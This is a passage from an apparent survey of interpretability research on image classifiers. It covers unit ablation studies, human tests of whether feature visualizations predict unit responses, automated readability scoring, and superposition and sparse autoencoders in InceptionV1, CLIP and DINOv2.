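The series covered little of the network in this much detail. *Thread*, the introduction to the series (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020), reports that InceptionV1 has about 10,000 units, so the ten curve detectors make up about 0.1 per cent of them. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, although they say that the basics of a family are usually clear at a glance. They also picked their examples for clarity. The circuits therefore show that composition happens in InceptionV1, but not how much of the network works this way. After thousands of hours studying the units, Olah and colleagues believe that most are understandable, but they did not test a random sample.

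### Selective units and overall performance

Two years before the circuits work, a group at DeepMind had questioned whether easily described units deserve so much attention. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's class selectivity, which is

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and r is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. A score of 1 means that only one class activates the unit, and 0 means that all classes activate it equally.

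They then set one unit at a time to zero, or one whole channel in a convolutional network, and measured how much the network's loss on new images rose. If selective units matter most to the network, removing them should raise the loss most. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to raise the loss less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels was no more damaging than removing unselective ones.

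Morcos and colleagues also linked reliance on single units to memorization. When they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, removing units reduced accuracy faster than it did in networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same images with true labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood removal better than the five that did worst. The researchers concluded that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying the images that excite single units may be misleading.

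The measure is of selectivity for classes, however, and they caution that the results may not apply to selectivity for features. A curve detector responds to clocks, cups and wheels, so its class selectivity is probably low even though its feature is easy to name. The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came almost entirely from the early layers, where removing a unit also did more harm than in later layers. One would expect this if early layers contain general-purpose features, such as edges and curves, that many classes share.

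### Beds and ski resorts

Removing a unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

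For more than half of the units in the network's fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of these drops could be due to chance, because the largest drop among 365 classes will be large even if the damage is random. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random weighted combinations of units. The largest drops were smaller in that case, so single units specialize more than random combinations do.

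The same experiments reproduced the earlier finding about selectivity. Removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more to accuracy on the worst-affected class. Both patterns appeared in one network, so the results do not contradict each other.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues went further and removed several units at once. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene classes. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training images, then removed the top units together and measured accuracy on other images. Testing on separate images guards against choosing units that only seemed important by chance. For ski resorts, the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and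 trees.

The middle column of the table gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The last column gives accuracy at choosing among all 365 scenes, where guessing would score 0.27 per cent.

| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
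| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 of the network's 512 units left it hardly able to recognize ski resorts but barely changed its overall accuracy. The pattern held for the other classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent on that class, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy on the class by an average of 3.6 points.

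The two designs differ in their starting point as well as in whether they cover one class or all of them. Morcos and colleagues started from selectivity and asked whether it predicts the harm from removing a unit, whereas Bau and colleagues measured the harm first and then looked at what the units detect. Removing one unit at a time can also mislead because units can be redundant, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out and Chen and colleagues found with attention heads.

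### Two conditions for representing a concept

These experiments make it possible to apply a stricter standard than a matching label. Freiesleben holds that a part of a network represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

1. **Coactivation:** the part is active when the input contains an instance of the concept.
2. **Functional role:** removing or altering the part removes or alters what the concept does in the network's prediction.

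For example, a part of the network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network cannot solve ordinary addition problems without it. The part can consist of several units, and a network may meet these conditions only approximately.

The curve detectors do well on the first condition, at least for clear curves. The evidence for the second is that their outgoing weights connect them to later units that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect if the network uses them as curve detectors. These weights show where the signal goes, but not what the classifier would get wrong without it. There is much less evidence of this kind for the car detector.

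The bed unit comes closer to meeting both conditions, because removing it harms recognition of the scenes in which beds matter. The ski-resort result is less direct, showing only that 20 units together are necessary for recognizing ski resorts and that the top four respond to things found there. To show that the snow unit represents snow, we would also want to see that removing it stops the network from using snow as evidence in other scenes.

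Freiesleben was not persuaded by the removal results of 2018, in which class accuracy fell by around 8 per cent on average and 50 per cent in an extreme case. He argued that removing even all 37 units labelled "airplane" in one ResNet would probably do little to its recognition of aeroplanes. The ski-resort experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because removing 20 units together reduced recognition to near chance. But Bau and colleagues chose those units because removing them harmed recognition, and units that merely share a label might matter less.

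The clearest case for the second condition comes from a network that Bau and colleagues studied, which was trained to generate pictures of churches instead of classifying images. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent, and the network filled the gaps with the walls and windows that would have been behind the trees. Switching on 20 door units added a door where there was a suitable wall or window, but almost never in the sky or in a tree. The units therefore control what appears in the image, and later layers fit the result to its surroundings. Nearly half the tree area remained after the tree units were switched off, so those units were not the only source of trees.

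### Hypotheses that could fail

In October 2020, seven months after the circuits series began, Leavitt and Morcos criticized the field in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* for relying on intuition. They argued that vivid pictures make people feel they understand a network, whether or not the pictures describe it correctly. They named earlier work by Olah's group among the studies that treat selective units as building blocks for understanding networks.

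They showed what they wanted by improving one hypothesis step by step. The claim that feature-selective units are the "foundation" of a network's function is too vague to be proved false. The claim that such units should exist could be proved false, but finding some is weak evidence that they matter. A better hypothesis is that removing selective units will lower accuracy. The strongest one specifies where and by how much: removing curve units should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are for curves. A rival hypothesis is that the network relies on curve directions that combine many units, in which case removing one of those directions should lower accuracy more than removing single units.

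The removal experiments on scenes satisfy part of this, because the harm fell on the classes one would predict. For instance, removing a unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. Zhou and colleagues tested the rival explanation less stringently, because they compared the units with random directions rather than directions chosen to match a feature.

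Olah and colleagues had addressed falsifiability before the critique appeared. They wrote that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change, and that for small enough circuits this becomes a matter of mathematics. They accepted that such a claim is much narrower than one about the whole network. They also defended qualitative work, noting that the discovery of cells under the microscope was a qualitative result. The hand-built curve detector, which followed in January 2021, is a test that could have failed.

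This answers the critique better for curves than for the general claim that most units are understandable. A failed reconstruction would have refuted one explanation of ten units but not the general claim, because a supporter could have blamed an unlucky choice of example. Testing the general claim would require choosing units at random and deciding beforehand what counts as an explanation.

### Recent experiments on vision models

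Newer studies have tried to follow circuits into layers where single units have several meanings. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, returned to layers 4a to 4e of InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a long list. Here each position in the image could use only 32 features. To link features across layers, Bozoukov found the pattern of activity most closely related to a feature, switched it off, and looked for the pattern in the next layer that changed most. Bozoukov then found the feature in that layer that best matched the changed pattern.

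One circuit found in this way begins in layer 4b with features for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both lead to a more general animal feature in 4c, which leads to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in 4d. The first step resembles the earlier dog-head circuit, in which the network also handled left and right separately and then merged them. The evidence is slight because Bozoukov presents only a handful of examples and does not measure whether switching off a feature affects classification. Bozoukov also had trouble describing the 4c feature, calling it animals' faces in one place and animals near the bottom of the image in another.

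Interventions on image transformers have mostly targeted parts larger than individual features. Doshi and colleagues' experiment on DINOv2, for example, is good causal evidence that recognizing arrangement depends on the middle layers, but it doesn't identify the features involved.

### Why a circuit does not prove that depth is needed

The curve circuit is direct evidence of composition because it shows the earlier features, the weights that combine them and the resulting feature. It is much weaker evidence that extra layers make a network more capable. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in the eight-layer AlexNet as well as in InceptionV1 and a 50-layer ResNet, so detecting curves does not require the extra layers of the deeper networks.

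Removing a part also shows only what a finished network relies on. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty that discouraged units from becoming selective for classes, and these networks did about as well as networks trained without it, and sometimes better. A network trained without the penalty may still suffer when it loses its selective units, because it has learned to rely on them. Likewise, InceptionV1 could need a circuit that a differently trained network would not.

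A single layer with a large enough kernel could detect curves by comparing the image directly with arc-shaped templates. It would probably need separate templates for different radii, colours and textures, whereas InceptionV1 reuses the same edge and line detectors for all of them. Depth may well save units, then. To find out how many units it saves, researchers would have to train shallow networks to detect the same curves equally well, as Urban and colleagues did for whole image classifiers.

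## Tests of whether the pictures explain the units

To trace a circuit, researchers first need to know what its units detect, and they usually work this out from pictures. If the pictures explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new images. Since 2020, researchers have been testing whether people can do this.

### Choosing between two photographs

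Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the test that most later experiments use. A participant sees nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that excite it least. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, appear between them. The participant picks the one that excites the unit more, and would be right half the time by guessing.

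Borowski and colleagues tested ten participants on units from InceptionV1. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time with images synthesized by Olah and colleagues' method, so the images do help. With photographs from the dataset, which were meant only as a baseline, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Photographs may have an advantage because the test images are also photographs, but the pictures are meant to explain how a network responds to images of that kind.

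Accuracy was high in most layers, so people could match both the simple patterns of early layers and the objects of later ones. Experts did no better than lay people. Units hand-picked for their clear pictures, mostly by Olah and colleagues, were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference could be due to chance. This partly answers the worry that published pictures show only the best cases. But Borowski and colleagues stress that they made the test as easy as they could, and that its results are an upper limit on how much the pictures help.

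Olah and colleagues had argued that synthesized images separate the cause of a unit's response from things that merely appear alongside that cause, such as the lawn behind a dog. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering parts of photographs. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit. In one copy, a plain square covered the place where it reduced the response most. In the other, the square covered the place where it reduced the response least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

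People who saw no pictures of the unit were right 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they guessed that the main object mattered. People who saw synthesized images were right about 67 per cent of the time, as were those who saw dataset examples or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Synthesized images helped a little, but no more than photographs, even on a test of what causes the unit's response.

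### Nine models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph test to find out whether newer and larger networks are easier to interpret. Two reasons to expect this were that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and that a larger network has more units, so it might not need to give one unit several meanings.

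Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others included wider and deeper convolutional networks, transformers, and two CLIP models trained on 400 million captioned images. To choose each unit, the researchers picked a random layer, then a random unit within it, so that wide late layers would not dominate the sample. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed checks on whether people were paying attention.

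With dataset examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine models. They did worse with synthesized images for every model tested that way. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, even though DenseNet-201 has about nine times as many layers. The newest designs were slightly harder to interpret. Most differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

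Zimmermann and colleagues also compared the layers within each model. In most models, a layer's position hardly predicted how well people did. In the two CLIP models, however, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than earlier ones. The same architectures trained on the much smaller ImageNet showed this pattern far more weakly, so the training data or the captions probably matter more than depth.

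### Photographs from below the peak

In all these experiments, the test photographs came from the extremes of a unit's range of responses. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart with less extreme test photographs but the same example images. At the first level of difficulty, the exciting photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, so about 12,800 of the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs excited the unit more.

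Even at this level, people's accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesized images and dropped sharply with dataset examples. Accuracy with dataset examples fell further when the photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy at the extremes were not reliably the easiest on the harder tests.

The harder test would be unfair if a unit's responses formed separate clusters, because the examples and the test photographs might then come from different clusters. Zimmermann and colleagues checked 15 units in GoogLeNet and found that each had a single smooth distribution, so they expected strong and moderate responses to have similar causes. But a smooth distribution does not guarantee this. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a ResNet-50 unit that responds most strongly to snow and skiing and moderately to dogs and similar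 animals, so someone who had seen only its strongest examples would have no reason to pick a dog.

People may also fail the harder test because the unit's feature is rare. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories makes up about 0.1 per cent of the photographs. A perfect detector for one category would respond most strongly to that 0.1 per cent, so its weaker responses, including those at the 99th percentile, would have to depend on something else. This problem affected *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), an earlier method by Oikarinen and Weng for labelling units automatically. Its labels fitted the top 0.1 per cent of images well, but images drawn from the top 1 and 5 per cent often showed quite different things. Labels for colours continued to fit better than labels for objects, which appear in fewer images.

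A description based on a unit's strongest responses can therefore be accurate for those responses and still be of little use for most photographs. How much this matters depends on whether the network uses the weaker responses. To measure this, Oikarinen and Weng set each unit in ResNet-50 to zero and recorded how much the network's loss and accuracy changed on each of 50,000 photographs. They then calculated how much of a unit's total effect came from the photographs that activated it most. The table compares units in an early and a late group of layers.

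| Photographs, most exciting first | Early layers | Late layers | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 3.5% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 | 14.8% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 59.5% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The nine photographs that people usually see therefore account for well under 1 per cent of a unit's effect. The strongest responses matter more in late layers, where each of the top 100 photographs has about ten times the average effect, but most of the effect still comes from other photographs. The calculation counts increases and decreases alike, so many tiny changes can add up to a large share. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports a similar result from a different kind of test, in which blanking out lower ranges of activity in a network's last convolutional layer changed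 its predictions about as much as blanking out the highest range.

Oikarinen and Weng suggest describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. For instance, a unit's predicted response to an image might be 2 times the probability that the image shows a dog plus 1 times the probability that it shows a pet. Researchers can test such a description on any image, including those that excite the unit only moderately.

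### A program that takes the test

Testing people is slow and expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. It uses an existing measure of how similar two images look to people. For each of the two test photographs, the program calculates

score = average similarity to the exciting images − average similarity to the unexciting images

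and chooses the photograph with the higher score. A larger gap between the two scores counts as a more confident answer. A unit's readability is the average probability that the program assigns to the correct photograph over 20 such choices.

For the units that people had already judged, the program's results correlated at 0.80 with the human results. Random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect program to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then had the program pick the untested units it predicted would be the 42 easiest and 42 hardest in each of two networks, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed its predictions.

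The program can choose correctly without identifying any feature, as long as a unit's strongest images look alike and differ from its weakest. People may well do more than this, but a high score does not prove that they have understood the unit. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate automatic measures for two aspects of readability: how clear the common theme of the example images is, and whether they contain several distinct themes.

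Zimmermann and colleagues applied their program to more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored as the most readable. More accurate models tended to be less readable, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The best units scored about equally well in all the models, so most of the difference between models came from the worst units.

Testing so many units revealed a relation to depth that the 2023 experiments could not have shown reliably. On average, readability starts high, falls over the first fifth of the layers, rises steadily through most of the rest, and drops again in the last tenth. The rise fits the common idea that later layers have recognizable features, but the two falls do not. Wider layers were also more readable, so the researchers suggested that widening a network might help more than adding layers, though they cautioned that other things, including a layer's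 depth, may vary with width.

The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through training. The average readability of its units rose steeply during the first pass through the training images, mostly in the later layers, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colour, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize. If so, some of the changes that make a network more capable also make its units harder to read.

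### Ruling out the wrong answer

The two-photograph test makes comparisons between models unreliable because participants can sometimes answer by elimination. If the unexciting images all show corn and one of the test photographs does too, the other is probably correct, whatever the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this by replacing the exciting examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a transformer.

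In 2023, people scored 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Measured from these new baselines, the gains are about 23 and 26 points, so the transformer has the larger gain. Nobody has published such baselines for the other seven models, so the 2023 ranking is uncertain. The drop in accuracy on less extreme photographs is safer evidence, because it compares each model with itself.

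Colin and colleagues designed two tests that participants cannot pass by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants see a synthesized image and nine photographs that excite a feature, with the regions it responds to marked. In one test, they click where they think the feature occurs in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words, and a program measures how well each description matches the marked regions and how closely different people's descriptions agree. The features are combinations of units found by a sparse autoencoder. Using these combinations should reduce the problem of units with several meanings.

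The table gives results from 377 participants. Higher is better in every column, and confidence runs from 1 to 5.

| Model | Clicks | Match with images | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, smaller, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
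| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The four general-purpose models at the bottom were all less readable than the ViT-B of the same size. All six are standard designs with 12 transformer layers, so depth cannot explain the differences. DINOv2 and SigLIP came last in the clicking test, although both did far better than a label-trained transformer at recognizing how the parts of an object are arranged. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they located those features worst and agreed least when describing them, so feeling that one understands a feature is a poor guide to whether one does.

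Readability did not track performance on any of the tasks Colin and colleagues examined, but six models are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Models whose features respond in small, concentrated regions scored higher on readability. The scoring rule for clicks cannot explain this, because it puts concentrated features at a disadvantage. A click on a spot with the image's average response scores 50, but if 80 per cent of the image is below that average, random clicks would average 35. The experiment covers only each model's final features and does not show how readability changes from layer to layer.

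### Do visualizations excite the same units as photographs?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether synthesized images are reliable without using human judgement. They first showed that someone can build a network whose synthesized images have nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. Few networks are built this way, so their check of an ordinary InceptionV1 is more important.

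Each unit in the network's last layer stands for one ImageNet category, so there is no doubt about what it is meant to detect. If an image synthesized for the cat unit shows what the network looks for in cats, it should produce similar activity in the earlier layers to photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues tested this for ten random categories. At each layer they calculated

(v − d) / (s − d)

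where s is the average similarity in activity between two photographs of the same category, d is the similarity between photographs of different categories, and v is the similarity between a photograph and an image synthesized for its category. The result is 1 if the synthesized image resembles photographs of its category as closely as they resemble one another. It is 0 if the resemblance is no greater than between, for example, a cat and an aeroplane.

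The result was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Low values in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, because a synthesized cat may well have different edges and colours from a photographed one. But the values were also low in layers that Olah and colleagues described as detecting patterns and parts of objects, where a synthesized cat should have something in common with a photographed one.

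One possible explanation is that synthesized images look unusual. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs of objects outside ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of object still produced more similar activity than a synthesized image and a matching ImageNet photograph did. Unfamiliar content alone therefore does not explain the result, though synthesized images may be more unusual for the network than any photograph.

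The method of comparison may also lower the scores, because it compares activity position by position and a synthesized image often repeats a pattern across the whole frame. Such an image could excite the same channels as a photograph, but in different places, and still score low. The check also covers only one network, one way of synthesizing images, and units in the last layer. The low scores are good evidence that these images excite the final unit by a different route through the network than photographs do, but the two kinds of image could still share features.

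Dataset examples pass this check automatically, because they are photographs, though they can still show things that merely accompany the feature.

### Two functions with the same extremes

Even a perfect picture of what excites a unit most would leave much of its behaviour open. A unit is a function that assigns a number to each image, and the pictures show where that function is largest and smallest. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this is not enough to predict the values in between. Two functions of a single input x between 0 and 1 show why:

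f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

g(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

| x | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| g(x) | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. Each also has a flat stretch, but tilting it slightly would make the minimum and maximum unique. Someone who knows only these two points has to make the same prediction for both functions. At x = ½, f is 0 and g is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least ½ for one of them. Always predicting ½ is never wrong by more than ½, so knowing where the extremes lie does not improve on this constant guess in the worst case.

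The theorem extends this result to neural networks in general. For any unit and any prediction method, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the method does no better than the constant guess. The method also cannot reliably determine whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function always rises, or is made of straight pieces, does not help, because f and g have both properties.

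A strict limit on steepness can help. The slopes of f and g reach 2, but if no slope could exceed 1, the only function with these extremes would be the straight line from 0 to 1. Deep networks, however, can compute very steep functions. Telgarsky's sawtooth with 1,024 pieces reaches its maximum at 512 points, and a picture of one of those points would show almost nothing about the rest of the function.

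The argument also applies to dataset examples, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby. However, the theorem guarantees only that a misleading counterpart exists for every unit, not that training would ever produce one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They acknowledge that nobody knows how often training produces such functions, and that finding out would require solving large open problems in learning theory.

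The experiments with people suggest that trained units are not arbitrary. Participants could not have scored 82 or 92 per cent in the first experiments if pictures of the extremes were no guide to other images. The theorem allows for this, because a person's expectations may happen to suit a particular unit. But those scores came from photographs near the extremes. Results with synthesized images at the 99th percentile were near chance, which shows that predictions can fail even a short way from the extremes.

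Simpler units should be easier to predict, and Geirhos and colleagues found some early evidence for this in 84 units of InceptionV1. They started from photographs that excited a unit and changed the pixels step by step to excite it more. Units tended to be easier for people to predict when the best direction of change stayed nearly the same over the first steps, with a correlation of 0.36. But the researchers found no such relation for the straightness of the whole path, so the evidence is weak.

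In their 2017 article, Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they recommended combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues likewise advise using the pictures to form hypotheses, then testing these by other means. The work on curve detectors did this for ten units. The pictures suggested that the units detect curves, but most of the evidence came from other tests, such as the hand-built replacement.

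## Features spread over many units and many layers

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, like the ResNet-50 unit that responds to both snow and dogs. The network may still represent snow and dogs separately, as two patterns of activity across many units. If it does, people might be able to understand the network's features even though they failed to predict that one unit's responses.

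### Five features in two units

A unit can be polysemantic even when the layer has enough units to give each feature its own. In the rotated layer described earlier, two units each responded to a mixture of dogs and lamps, although the layer had only those two features to store. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reserves the term superposition for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions, which here means units. To prove superposition, researchers therefore have to identify more features than units, whereas a single unit is enough to show polysemanticity.

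*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explained why a network would spread features over many units. Photographs contain many more useful things to detect than a layer has units, and most of those things are absent from any one place in an image. Two features that rarely occur together can share units without much confusion.

Their smallest example has five features and two units. A list x gives the strength of each feature, the two units hold h = Wx, and the network tries to recover the list as

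x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, a column of W, and the network estimates the feature's strength from how far h points along wᵢ. When all five features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

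The table shows the calculation for the pentagon, with each direction of length 1 and b equal to zero. The last two columns give the recovered strengths.

| Feature | Direction | Only feature 1 present | Features 1 and 3 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0 |

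The first unit responds to all five features and the second to four of them, so neither represents a single feature. When only feature 1 is present, features 2 and 5 get false readings of 0.31, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Setting b to −0.31 removes these but also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. When features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, the units have the same values as for feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. The network's strongest output is then for feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is present 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 8 per cent of inputs, so such errors are uncommon.

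ReLU makes the pentagon arrangement worthwhile. Suppose all five features matter equally and only one is present at a time, at full strength. Storing two features at right angles and losing the other three gives a total squared error of 3 over the five cases. The pentagon's total is 7.5 without ReLU but only 0.95 with it, because ReLU removes the large negative readings.

A layer of n units has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in a layer of 1,000 units typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute the absolute values of overlapping features. They suggest that trained networks may be simulating much larger ones in which every feature has its own unit.

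Elhage and colleagues admitted that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy model. The toy model's features are known in advance, but nobody has a list of the features in an image classifier, or even an agreed definition of a feature. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably give a unit, and conceded that this is slightly circular. They rejected defining it as a property that people understand, because a network might use properties that people have not recognized. By the definition they preferred, even a perfect list of a layer's features could contain many that people cannot read. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions the more basic assumption that each feature corresponds to a single direction.

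### Are random directions as good as units?

Doubts about single units predate this theory. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most excited single units in a handwritten-digit network and an AlexNet, then did the same for random weighted combinations of units. Both sets of images looked equally coherent. One random combination, for instance, responded most to digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activity as a whole rather than in individual units.

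Bau and colleagues tested this claim with a rotation experiment and found that random directions matched far fewer concepts than units did. Their experiment is the stronger evidence because it compared responses with labels over a whole image collection, while Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of top images. A network tends to give similar images similar activity, so the top images for almost any direction will have something in common.

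Outperforming random directions does not show that units are the best directions available. In a layer of several hundred units, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature's direction, so it is easy to outperform. To look for better directions, researchers need a method that works without knowing the features in advance.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual method is the sparse autoencoder. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used a standard version. If h is a layer's activity, the autoencoder computes

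z = ReLU(A(h − c) + d) and ĥ = Bz + c

Here z is a long list of feature strengths, usually many times longer than h, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from it. Each column of B is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the tables A and B and the constants c and d to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. The autoencoder could rebuild the activity from any large enough set of directions, but the penalty makes training favour directions that can rebuild it with a few features per image. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features, setting the rest to zero.

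In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together at full strength rebuild the activity perfectly, and so does feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. The penalty is 2λ for the pair but only 0.62λ for feature 2, so the autoencoder should report feature 2. This preference is usually right, because single features are more common than pairs, but it is wrong here because features 1 and 3 were the active ones.

In 2024 Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. The known curve-detecting units did not cover every angle, and Gorton found more curve detectors that filled the gaps. These detectors were combinations of units, so researchers could not have found them by examining units one at a time. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into features with clearer meanings.

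### Sparse features in CLIP and DINOv2

Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP, an image transformer trained on captioned images, with DINOv2, one trained on images alone. They trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on each model's patch tokens, the lists of numbers that represent small squares of the image. One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of them, and DINOv2 had no reliable counterpart to that feature either.

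These comparisons rely on looking through examples. The failure to find a Brazil feature in DINOv2 could also be due to the autoencoder, since a different one might have found it. Stevens and colleagues therefore also ran interventions. They changed one entry of z, rebuilt the activity, and added back the part of h that the autoencoder did not reconstruct, so that only the chosen feature differed. They report that changing features for birds' markings altered the predicted species in the expected way.

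In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied how features change with depth by training a separate autoencoder with 12,288 features for each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. They used only the class token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image. ImageNet's categories belong to a tree of concepts in which, for example, a corgi is a kind of dog. For each feature, Olson and colleagues found the smallest branch of this tree containing all the categories that activated the feature, and calculated what share of the branch's categories activated it.

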